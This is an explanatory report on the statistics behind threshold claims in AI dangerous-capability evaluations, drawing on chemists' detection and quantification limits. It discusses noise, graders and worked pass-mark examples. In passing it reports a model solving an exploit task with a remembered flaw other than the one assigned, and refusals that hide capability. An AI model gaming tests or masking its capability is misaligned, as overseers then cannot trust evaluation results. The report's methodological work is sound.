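# Detection limits, quantification limits and threshold claims in AI capability evaluations

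## What a threshold claim says and what a score must show to support it

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Developers, government institutes and independent laboratories run such evaluations on new models, often to find out whether a model can do something dangerous well enough to matter. A threshold claim states that a system's ability, called the target capability, is above or below a given level. The evidence is usually a score on a test of something other than the target capability, and the score would change a little if the evaluators ran the test again. How far such a score can support a threshold claim is a statistical question. Analytical chemists, who must decide from fluctuating instrument readings whether a water sample contains a trace of lead, worked out most of the answer decades ago.

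*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". This account separates competence from performance, so a system that performs badly because it refuses or misreads its instructions may still be competent at the task.

### Thresholds in developers' safety policies

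Threshold claims matter because companies have tied obligations to them. METR, an independent evaluator, surveyed twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that most set capability thresholds and compare them with evaluation results. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy it first wrote in 2023 as a set of if-then commitments. If a model exceeds a certain level of, say, biological skill, the company should bring in stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

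OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. Both levels are defined by what a model can do rather than by a test score. In biology, High means the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. In AI self-improvement, it means the model helps OpenAI as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

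Companies must connect descriptions like these to tests, and they differ in how firmly they do so beforehand. Google runs "early warning evaluations" and, under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets alert thresholds that should trigger before a model reaches the level of real concern. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. The drawback is that if evaluators choose the deciding test after seeing the results, nobody can say how often their procedure goes wrong, because an error rate applies only to a rule fixed in advance.

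### Why evaluators test something else

Testing directly whether a model helps novices make a pathogen would require having novices try to make one. Nobody should run that experiment, so evaluators use a different test, called a proxy, in place of the target task.

A proxy task can be quite different from the dangerous task it represents. In one test from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, the model must predict how well three bat coronaviruses enter cells through the matching receptor proteins of 35 mammals. The laboratory data came from harmless pseudoviruses that cannot reproduce, and the experiment introduced no new mutations. OpenAI acknowledges that this task is less relevant to the threat than the design problem it stands in for, but still considers the test informative because both require much the same biological reasoning.

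Evaluators also use proxies because direct studies are slow. Anthropic supported a large wet-lab trial, in which people work at a real laboratory bench, and found the results ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

A proxy can also measure the wrong thing without anyone intending it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of vulnerability research, the search for unknown security flaws in software. The model is given code with a flaw in it and passes if it uses the flaw to fetch a hidden piece of text. The model may remember the solution if the flaw appeared in its training data, or look it up online if it did not. Cutting off the internet prevents the lookup but makes the test unlike a real attack, since real attackers have the internet. OpenAI met the memory problem with Astra, which scored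 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser-engine flaws into working attacks. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by using a different one it remembered.

### From capability to claim

Nobody observes a system's true target capability directly, so evaluators score the system on a proxy and use the score to estimate that capability. They then compare the estimate with the threshold and make their threshold claim.

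OpenAI's biology assessment of Astra is an example of this. The company hypothesises that hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice, so its four proxies for the High level test laboratory know-how, mostly through questions about what went wrong in a procedure. Each has a cut-off based on the performance of human experts, which OpenAI calls an "indicative threshold".

| Proxy | Questions | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
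|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The first source of error is the gap between a model's capability and its score. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra scores well below the cut-off if refusals count as failures and well above it if they count as successes. The refusals amount to 16 of the 60 questions. OpenAI counts them as successes to get a cautious upper figure. The raw score errs on the low side, and OpenAI's framework treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what users may later get out of a model. Nobody has measured how much of the true capability this proxy brings out, which chemists would call its recovery. The choice of questions adds further random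 error.

OpenAI compares the 48.4% score directly with the cut-off, without converting it into an estimate of how much the model would help a novice. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the cut-off, which has errors of its own. For TroubleshootingBench, the cut-off is the 80th percentile of 12 scientists' scores, which in a group that small is close to the third-best score. Even if that percentile were measured perfectly, it would describe how experts perform, and it would take a separate judgement to conclude that a model at that level would meaningfully help a novice.

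After the adjustment for refusals, three of the four scores exceeded their cut-offs, though OpenAI thinks two of those three tests may be saturated, meaning they are now so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong systems. For its final claim, OpenAI decided as a precaution to treat Astra as High, and added that wet-lab studies might change the conclusion.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets out three requirements for any inference from a test to the world outside it. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must resemble those the system will receive in use, and success must reflect a real property of the system that extends beyond the particular questions. Adding more questions of the same kind helps only with sample size. Kaur compares the other two requirements to the problem of surrogate endpoints in medicine, where researchers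 measure, say, blood pressure because heart attacks take years to count. Blood pressure supports a claim about heart attacks only if it predicts them in the patients concerned.

### Errors, bounds and three verdicts

Some statistical terms are needed to say how good a claim is. Suppose evaluators run the same test on the same system five times and get 60, 64, 61, 65 and 60 (invented numbers), an average of 62. The standard deviation describes how far the results typically lie from that average. To calculate it, the evaluators square the five distances to get 4, 4, 1, 9 and 4, add these to get 22, divide by one less than the number of runs, and take the square root, which is about 2.3. When results follow a bell curve, roughly two-thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two.

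Evaluators need a calibration curve to infer capabilities from scores. They take several reference systems whose target capability they already know from a slower, better method, run the proxy on each, and fit a line through the results. The line gives the expected score at each level of capability, and evaluators can read it backwards to find the capability that most plausibly lies behind a score. The residual standard deviation measures how far the reference systems' scores typically fall from those the line predicts.

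An estimate from such a line also has a standard deviation, which confidence bounds express. Over many repeated evaluations, the method for calculating a 95% lower bound gives a number at or below the true value 95% of the time, and the method for a 95% upper bound gives one at or above it equally often. If the estimates follow a bell curve of known width, the bounds are 1.645 standard deviations below and above the estimate. For an estimate of 50 with a standard deviation of 6, the lower bound is about 40 and the upper bound about 60.

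If the threshold is 35, the lower bound exceeds it, and the evaluators may claim that the system is above the threshold. If the threshold is 65, the upper bound is below it, and they may claim that the system is below the threshold. If the threshold is 45, it lies between the bounds, and they can claim neither, although the estimate is five points above it.

A false positive occurs when an evaluation finds a capability present, or above the threshold, when it is not, and a false negative occurs when it misses a capability that is there. Gekker and colleagues describe the harms of each error: a missed capability can lead to a dangerous release, while too strict a test holds back useful models and erodes trust in the warnings that matter. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) gives more weight to false negatives, reversing the usual priorities of behavioural science. With 95% bounds, a system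 below the threshold gets the verdict "above" at most one time in twenty, and a system above it gets "below" at most as often, provided the calibration and the bell curve are sound.

The undecided verdict keeps a failure to detect something from being taken as evidence of safety. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* similarly says that researchers who find no significant effect should test whether the effect lies within limits they set beforehand, rather than report "no difference". Kaur shows how little a clean result can mean. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, that result is 0.77 times as likely under a true harm rate of one in 1,000 as under a rate of one in 2,000, where a ratio of 1 would be no evidence for either rate over the other.

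OpenAI's procedure allows something like the three verdicts. Its Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. But the group may find that a model has not crossed the threshold when the automated scores stay under their cut-offs. This is easier to meet than requiring an upper bound below the threshold, because a score just under the cut-off would pass.

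In practice, undecided cases are common near the thresholds that matter. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, and admits that its own uncertainty made a weak case for anyone else to act. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) did determine that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was below a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling out this capability was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

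OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI tightened security and paused some internal work on the model without waiting for a firmer answer. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. Astra's perfect ExploitBench score was not enough to decide the question, because the model might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI gave more weight to a new test with 20 recently disclosed flaws, and to trials in which Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system through previously unknown flaws. This is strong evidence, though the threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and outside testers at the security firm Irregular saw no successful attack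 on a fully hardened target. OpenAI relied on judgement to generalise from a few systems to many, and it gave no confidence bound for that conclusion.

### The chemists' version, and an invented example

Chemists have long faced this problem. NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, a short history from the US standards institute, describes customers who want a yes-or-no answer, such as whether something is safe, from instruments of finite precision. In 1968 the chemist Lloyd Currie separately defined the level at which to decide that a substance is present, the amount a method can reliably detect, and the amount it can measure well.

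AI evaluation has only recently begun to adopt these ideas, and only in part. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists better measurement science for AI risk among the open areas of research, and Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, found no earlier language-model evaluation that used the chemists' approach to set a pass mark. Part of the difficulty is that evaluators can't prepare a model with a known amount of capability the way a chemist can prepare a solution with a known amount of lead.

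An invented example can simply assume that difficulty away. Eight reference systems have known target capabilities of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 70 points. The proxy has 400 tasks, and the score is the percentage of them that a system solves. The line through the eight results is

score = 10 + 0.8 × capability,

with a residual standard deviation of 4 points of score. A system with none of the target capability should therefore score about 10, perhaps through lucky guesses. That expected score is the baseline. The threshold is a target capability of 30. A new system, whose capability nobody knows, solves 168 of the 400 tasks and so scores 42. Its developer wants to know whether it is above the threshold, below it, or too close to call.

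## Sources of noise in an evaluation score

All three of Currie's levels are multiples of the standard deviation of the measurement, so an evaluator who underestimates that standard deviation sets all three too low. An AI system's score varies with the tasks the evaluators happened to choose, chance in the system's attempts, the grader, and the computers that run the test. Two systems with the same level of the target capability can also score differently. More testing reduces only some of this noise.

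### Tasks and attempts

A language model chooses each word partly at random, so it may solve a task once and fail it the next time. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on its third.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separated this luck from luck in the choice of tasks. It treats the n tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar tasks. Suppose the system attempts each task K times and solves it with probability p on each attempt, where p differs from task to task.

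A single attempt scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its variance, the square of its standard deviation, is p(1 − p), and averaging K independent attempts divides that by K. If A is the average of p(1 − p) over the pool, luck in the attempts adds A/K to the variance of a task's result. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so p varies across the pool, with a variance of T. The variance for one randomly drawn task is therefore T + A/K. The score is an average over n independent tasks, which divides the sum by n:

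variance of the score = (T + A/K) / n.

More tasks shrink both parts, while more attempts shrink only A.

The new system in the invented example solved 168 of 400 tasks. Suppose it always solves 120 of them, never solves 184, and solves each of the other 96 half the time, and that the pool has the same mix. Only the uncertain tasks, 24% of the total, contribute to A, which is 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.06. T is the average of p² minus the square of the average p, which is 0.36 − 0.1764 = 0.1836.

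| Tasks | Attempts at each | Total attempts | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 points |
| 400 | 2 | 800 | 2.3 points |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 2.2 points |
| 400 | unlimited | unlimited | 2.1 points |
| 800 | 1 | 800 | 1.7 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.1 points |

Evaluators get twice the precision from the same 2,000 attempts when they spread them over new tasks instead of repeating old ones. But new tasks cost money to write and check, so repeating old ones can still be cheaper.

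Real tests can be just as lopsided. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed or failed about 80% of the problems on all five runs, so there was little random variation for repetition to average out. Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and 23% at most. These figures come from runs at a fairly low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. A test with more problems of middling difficulty would gain more from repetition.

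Agents that work through many steps seem to have more attempt noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. One agent averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The formula gives a standard deviation of 2.1 points for a single run when it includes variation from the choice of tasks, so attempt noise accounts for roughly half of that agent's variance.

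Bjarnason and colleagues found that attempt noise remained when they set the temperature to zero, and one agent's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller advises against setting it to zero because doing so can increase the variance between questions. If a model's chances on true-or-false questions range evenly from 0 to 1, then the variance between questions, T, is 1/12 and the variance between attempts, A, is 1/6. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so A falls to 0 and T rises to 1/4. The total variance for one attempt is still 1/4, but repeated attempts can no longer reduce any of it.

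Whether T belongs in the standard deviation depends on the claim. When two systems take the same test, a hard set of tasks lowers both scores, so much of that shift cancels in the difference. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models this way and found that attempt noise usually exceeded the remaining task noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable if the analysis ignores the pairing, 8 if it uses the pairing, and 2 to 4 if it also averages repeated attempts.

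A calibration curve benefits in the same way if the new system takes the same 400 tasks as the reference systems, because an unusually hard set lowers the whole curve. The remaining attempt noise has a standard error of √(0.06/400), or 1.2 points, which repeated attempts can reduce. For a claim about performance on the whole pool of tasks, made without calibration, the full standard error of 2.5 points applies.

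### Families of related tasks

The formula assumes independent tasks, but evaluators often write several tasks around the same document, program or procedure. A system that understands the document will tend to solve all of them. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences (the standard error is the standard deviation of an average). With s for a task's result and s̄ for the overall score, the correction is

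clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different tasks i and j in the same family. If both results in a pair tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the variance grows.

When every family has m tasks whose results correlate at ρ, the correction multiplies the variance by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the invented test's 400 tasks formed 40 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each family, the factor would be 3.7. The standard deviation would rise from 2.5 to 4.7 points, about what 108 independent tasks would give.

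Miller found corrections of this size in real tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, it raised the standard error by 10%.

Repeated attempts at one task form a family too, so running 99 problems five times does not give 495 independent results. Zhou and colleagues calculated that treating them as independent makes intervals about half as wide as they should be for a claim about new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in their ranking were too close to separate.

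### Small task sets

The usual confidence bounds rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Tests of dangerous capabilities often have too few tasks for this to hold. For instance, OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test has 60 questions, so Astra's raw score has a standard deviation of about 6 points, assuming the questions are independent and each is attempted once.

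Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for models whose true success rates they knew. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The intervals are least reliable when scores are near 0% or 100%. If a system fails all 20 tasks in a test, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the interval has zero width.

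The Wilson interval is a recommended way to report the uncertainty in a success rate. It contains every true success rate that would make the observed result reasonably likely. For 0 successes in 20 attempts, the 95% interval runs from 0% to 16%. A 95% Bayesian interval that starts from equal belief in every success rate also reaches 16%. An evaluator who reports only the zero as evidence that a dangerous skill is absent omits the fact that the true success rate could be one in seven.

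Small clustered tests are harder still. Clustered standard errors also came out too small in the simulations. Of the methods compared, only a Bayesian model that explicitly represents the families was reliable at every size. Bowyer and colleagues don't set a minimum number of tasks for the usual method to be safe, because it depends on the test. They note that the alternatives take no more effort and do no worse on large tests.

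### Graders

When no program can check an answer, evaluators often have a second language model grade it. The grader's mistakes add noise to the score and also shift it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. A system that gets nothing right scores 30%, because the grader accepts 30% of its wrong answers. A perfect system scores 90%, so the full range of ability covers only 60 points.

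If evaluators know those two rates, they can recover the true share of correct answers by subtracting 0.3 from the score and dividing by 0.6, but the division multiplies the noise by about 1.7. If a grader is right only 60% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, the divisor is 0.2 and the noise is multiplied by five. In such a case, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that this correction gave intervals about ten times as wide as those from newer methods. Lee and colleagues defend the correction because the newer methods can go wrong when the human-checked answers are a different mix from the answers in the test.

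Evaluators must also estimate the two rates from human-graded answers, and adding tasks to the test cannot remove the error in those estimates. In one case that Lee and colleagues worked out, an interval narrower than ten points required about 200 human-graded answers, even with unlimited test tasks. A grader may also judge one system's answers more accurately than another's, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction shared between systems is then unreliable.

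Graders also disagree with one another. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, extends the variance formula with a term G/M, where G is the variance between graders and M is the number of graders averaged. Adding tasks does not reduce this term, so confidence intervals that omit it become less trustworthy as a test grows, because they keep narrowing around a result that depends on the choice of grader. In a safety test with 141 items and three graders, differences between the graders made up 43.8% of the variance of the result, and their disagreements over particular items added 16.7%. A fixed grader that also marked the reference systems would add less variance, since the calibration line would already include its general strictness.

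Evaluators seldom publish the information needed to judge how noisy a score is. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. Some tests also use a language model to play the customer or user, and Caban cites work in which the choice of that model changed agents' success rates by up to 9 points.

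### Servers and test environments

The computer on which a coding agent runs its programs affects the agent's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment that varied only the memory and processing power available to the agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with strict limits, and the share of tasks that failed through infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

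Raising resources to as much as about three times the recommended level mostly prevented crashes on tasks the agent would have failed anyway, and the change in score stayed within the noise. Above that level, the agent began to solve tasks with methods that had previously needed more memory than was available, so the test was measuring something slightly different. Anthropic also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, but did not measure the effect. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set resources in version 4.0, and report fewer timeouts and errors.

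Tasks can be faulty. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents and barely changed the agents' ranking. Such defects matter much less for identifying the best agent than for a threshold claim, where a 12-point shift can move a system past a fixed cut-off.

### An audit of an unstable grader

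Zhu and Zhang planned to test whether a language model can predict from part of a solution whether the final answer will be right. They did not get to run that test because the model they used as a grader failed two stability checks with pass marks set in advance. Their audit covers 52,988 request attempts, but one of its two main results rests on 31 groups of solutions and the other on 100 repeated requests.

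In the first check, the grader read parts of four solutions to an arithmetic problem and gave the probability that each would end correctly. The researchers repeated the questions in the same session and compared the two rankings of the solutions, using a correlation that equals 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.400, below the required 0.90. In the second check, the grader ranked ten solutions at a time, and the researchers resent 100 requests unchanged at least a day later. The grader returned the same ranking for 78 of them, below the required 99. The technical records showed no sign of a problem in either check, because every request had received a valid reply.

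Zhu and Zhang traced the instability to three mechanisms. In an early version, the grader answered "A" or "B", and swapping which letter meant "correct" tended to reverse its rankings. The bias was about as large as the signal. Asking each question both ways and averaging the answers removed most of the effect of this bias.

The solutions also differed too little for the grader to have almost anything to rank. Only 16% of the problems had both right and wrong solutions among the four. The closest two probabilities in a group typically differed by 3 parts in 10 billion, while a probability typically moved by 0.007 when the grader repeated its answer. The order was therefore close to random even though each probability was quite stable. Averaging more answers would not have fixed this. In a simulated design with 748,000 calls, the grader failed the check in all 500 trials.

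Finally, identical requests can produce different outputs because companies process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can slightly change the arithmetic inside the model. A ranking of ten items magnifies such changes, since a single swap makes it a different ranking. In the replay that gave 78% agreement on full rankings, 98.6% of pairwise orderings agreed.

In a follow-up, the day's delay made little difference: median agreement was 0.805 between sessions on the same day and 0.800 between sessions on different days. Same-day medians for four providers' models ranged from 0.74 to 0.88. The researchers also ran a model on their own server, with software designed to give the same result whatever the batch size. Disagreement was 1.28% when the server was quiet and 10.75% when it was handling eight other streams of requests.

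No service Zhu and Zhang tested came near the required 0.99, so failing to reach it revealed little about this grader. They conclude that evaluators should measure the noise floor, the amount by which results move when nothing has changed, before fixing any threshold. Evaluators should then simulate the rule and adopt it only if a sound instrument would pass at least 90% of the time and a degraded one at most 10%. A pilot of about a thousand calls, 2% of what the study used, would have shown that both pass marks were unreachable. Evaluators can still fix the rule in advance if they run the pilot first and keep its data out of the final result. The pilot may also suggest a better rule. In Zhu and Zhang's simulation, combining five rankings into one raised exact agreement to 98%.

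The evidence for the first two mechanisms comes from one family of models on synthetic arithmetic, and the researchers say their choice of problems created the near-ties. The experiment on server load used one model on one machine. It shows that load can cause instability of this size, but not that load is the cause on commercial services. Zhu and Zhang do not conclude that language models are unusable as graders. A grader that only has to mark clearly different answers right or wrong should be steadier than their figure for full rankings suggests.

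### Differences between systems

Two systems with the same target capability can have different true scores on a proxy, because each does better than the other on some tasks. For example, Anthropic reports that on one statistical task in Terminal-Bench, some models begin by installing large software packages and run out of memory, while others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this kind of mismatch between models and questions made up 10.5% of the variance.

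More attempts do not reduce such differences. Adding tasks averages out a system's luck with particular tasks, but it does not remove a lasting advantage on the proxy, such as one gained by training on similar material. Such advantages limit how precise any calibration curve can be.

In the invented example, the residual standard deviation of 4 points corresponds to a variance of 16. If all the systems took the same 400 tasks once, with the same grader and on the same servers, attempt noise accounts for about 1.5 of that variance at scores near 42. The other 14.5 comes mostly from differences between systems, so even unlimited attempts at each task would reduce the standard deviation only from 4 to 3.8.

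## The critical score and the detection limit

In 1968 chemists had no agreed way to calculate the smallest amount of a substance an instrument could detect. Currie applied eight published definitions of "detection limit" to the same ten-minute count of a radioactive source, using a detector that registers 10% of decays and picks up 20 background counts a minute. According to NIST, the largest of the eight results was nearly 1,000 times the smallest. Some definitions had a faulty statistical justification or none, and chemists used the same terms for both the smallest amount a method can detect and the much larger amount it can measure well.

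In Currie's definitions, the analyst chooses a false positive rate, α, and a false negative rate, β. The critical level is the reading above which the analyst decides that the substance is present, and a sample with none of it exceeds that level with a probability of at most α. The detection limit is the smallest true amount whose reading exceeds the critical level with a probability of 1 − β. *Nomenclature in Evaluation of Analytical Methods Including Detection and Quantification Capabilities* (Currie, 1995) turned these definitions into international recommendations, with both error rates at 5% by default.

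### Deriving the two levels

Suppose an analyst knows the average reading of a blank, a sample with none of the substance, and that readings follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The analyst subtracts the blank's average from each reading to get a net signal, which averages zero for a blank. Only 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its centre, so the critical level is 1.645σ.

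Now suppose the sample contains some of the substance. The net signal follows a bell curve of the same width, centred on the true value. If the true value equals the critical level, half the readings fall below it, so the analyst misses the substance half the time. To reduce the misses to 5%, the true value must be another 1.645σ higher, which puts the detection limit at 3.29σ.

Analysts often measure a blank once alongside the sample and subtract that reading. Both readings carry noise, so the variance of the difference is σ² + σ² = 2σ² and its standard deviation is √2 × σ. The critical level and the detection limit both grow by the same factor of √2.

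| How well the analyst knows the blank | Critical level | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|
| Well known | 1.64σ | 3.29σ |
| Average of n readings | 1.64σ × √(1 + 1/n) | 3.29σ × √(1 + 1/n) |
| One paired reading | 2.33σ | 4.65σ |

These multiples assume that σ is known and the same at every level. EPA's *Detection and Quantification Capabilities* (2015), a US guide for laboratories that measure radioactivity, advises at least 20 blank readings to estimate σ accurately. With five readings, Currie replaces 1.645 with 2.13, and the true detection limit could be as high as 9.65 times the estimated standard deviation.

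In the measurement from 1968, σ grows with the signal because the variance of a count equals its expected value. The background is 200 counts in ten minutes, so σ is about 14 counts and the critical level is 23 counts above the background. With the extra noise at higher counts included, the detection limit is 2.71 + 3.29√200, or about 49 counts above the background. At 10% efficiency over ten minutes, a source would need about 49 decays a minute to produce that many counts.

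The same arithmetic applies to the invented AI test, where the baseline is a score of 10 and systems of equal capability scatter around the calibration line by 4 points. Ignoring error in the fitted line, the critical score is 10 + 1.645 × 4 = 16.6. The detection limit is a target capability of about 16 points, which corresponds to a score of 23.2.

The critical score depends heavily on the choice of σ. An evaluator who counted only the attempt noise of 1.2 points would set the critical score at 12. But the scores of systems with none of the target capability scatter by 4 points, so nearly a third of these systems would exceed it. According to Currie, the most serious pitfall in setting detection limits is giving too little attention to the size and variability of the blank.

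### Judging a result and describing a test

An evaluator uses the critical score to judge whether a system without the capability could plausibly have produced a given result. The detection limit describes the test itself. The evaluator can calculate it before running the test, to check whether the test would find a given level of capability.

Reporting the critical score as the detection limit causes confusion. A customer told that a method "detects" 5 micrograms will assume that it rarely misses that amount, when it misses it half the time. The US environmental regulator's terminology adds to this confusion. EPA's *Method Detection Limit* defines the limit as the lowest measured concentration that a laboratory can report, with 99% confidence, as distinguishable from a blank. This definition controls false positives but not false negatives, so the limit is a critical level despite its name.

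The popular three-sigma rule has the same defect. The IUPAC Gold Book, a standard dictionary of chemical terms, defines the limit of detection as the blank's average plus a chosen multiple of its standard deviation, and many chemists use three. Currie points out that using 3σ as both the threshold for judging results and the method's detection limit gives about 0.15% false positives and 50% false negatives. An analyst can keep 3σ for judging results, but must then state a detection limit of about 4.6σ to keep false negatives at 5%.

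The opposite mistake is to judge a result against the detection limit, which EPA says nobody should ever do. A sample exactly at the detection limit gives a reading below that limit half the time, so the analyst would again miss half the samples that the method is supposed to detect.

The terminology is still confusing. ASTM, a standards organisation, describes a "cornucopia" of terms that have built up since Currie's paper. Under the rules in DoD EDQW's *Detection and Quantitation Fact Sheet* (2026), US military contractors must report a "detection limit" and a "limit of detection" separately. The "detection limit" corresponds to Currie's critical level, and the "limit of detection" to Currie's detection limit.

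Cut-offs in AI evaluations have the same problem. OpenAI judges results on TroubleshootingBench against a cut-off of 36.4%, which works as a critical score. If the test's 156 questions are independent and the model attempts each once, a model with a true success rate of 36.4% scores below the cut-off about half the time, and a model with a true rate of 40% does so nearly a fifth of the time. A model needs a true rate of about 43% to exceed the cut-off 95% of the time. A score below 36.4% is therefore weak evidence that the true rate is below 36.4%, but much better evidence that it is below 43%.

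Both Currie and EPA tell laboratories to report the measured value and its uncertainty even when they detect nothing, and not to write "zero" or "less than the detection limit". *Detection and Quantification Capabilities and the Evaluation of Low-Level Data* (Currie, 1999) lists biased reporting of such results among the problems that remained after the international agreement on definitions. Replacing a number with "not detected" removes information the reader could use to calculate an upper bound.

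### A pass mark for 100 tasks

Suppose a test has 100 independent tasks, and a system without the target capability has exactly a 10% chance of solving each one. It solves 10 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. By the bell-curve formula, the critical score is 10 + 1.645 × 3 = 14.9, so 15 or more successes would count as a detection.

That pass mark is slightly too low. Adding up the exact binomial probabilities gives a 7.3% chance of 15 or more successes and a 4.0% chance of 16 or more. No whole number gives exactly 5%. In such cases, EPA uses the lowest value that keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level, so the critical count is 16.

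The detection limit is the true success rate at which a system scores 15 or fewer only 5% of the time, which here is about 22%. The formula 3.29σ would have given 20%, because it doesn't account for the count varying more at 22% than at 10%, or for the pass mark being rounded up. A system with a true rate of 16% would reach the pass mark only 54% of the time, so an evaluator should not say that this test "detects success rates of 16%".

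Other pass marks trade one kind of error for the other.

| Successes needed | False positive rate | Detection limit (5% missed) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20% | 19% |
| 16 | 4.0% | 22% |
| 20 (more than three standard deviations above the baseline) | 0.2% | 27% |

Currie notes that 5% is only a default, and that some circumstances call for stricter control of one error. If missing a dangerous capability is much worse than a false alarm, an evaluator might choose a critical count of 13, but this lowers the detection limit by only three points and raises the false alarm rate to one in five. Using 400 tasks would help more. The critical count would be 51 and the detection limit about 16%, reducing the gap between the baseline and the detection limit from 12 points to 6.

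The calculation relies on the tasks being independent. If the 100 tasks came in ten families of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each family, the standard deviation would rise from 3 to 5.8 tasks and the critical count to about 20.

### The minimum detectable effect

AI researchers who do this kind of planning usually calculate a minimum detectable effect instead. This is the smallest true difference that a study would detect with a stated probability, called its power. The convention is 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, which allows a 2.5% chance of a false positive in each direction. The critical value is then 1.96 standard errors, and 80% power adds another 0.84, so the minimum detectable effect is 2.80 standard errors.

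For two models that take the same n questions, Miller gives

minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × √((ω² + A₁/K₁ + A₂/K₂) / n),

where ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' chances of success, A₁ and A₂ are their average attempt variances, and K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of attempts at each question. With ω² = 1/9 and no attempt noise, a test needs about 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points. In a noisier example with 198 questions, ten attempts at each instead of one reduce the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

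This is the same idea as Currie's detection limit, but with a false negative rate of 20%. Missing an effect of the stated size one time in five may be acceptable for a small product improvement, but much less so for a dangerous capability. Reducing the false negative rate to 5% would raise the multiple from 2.80 to 3.60 and the number of questions from 969 to about 1,600.

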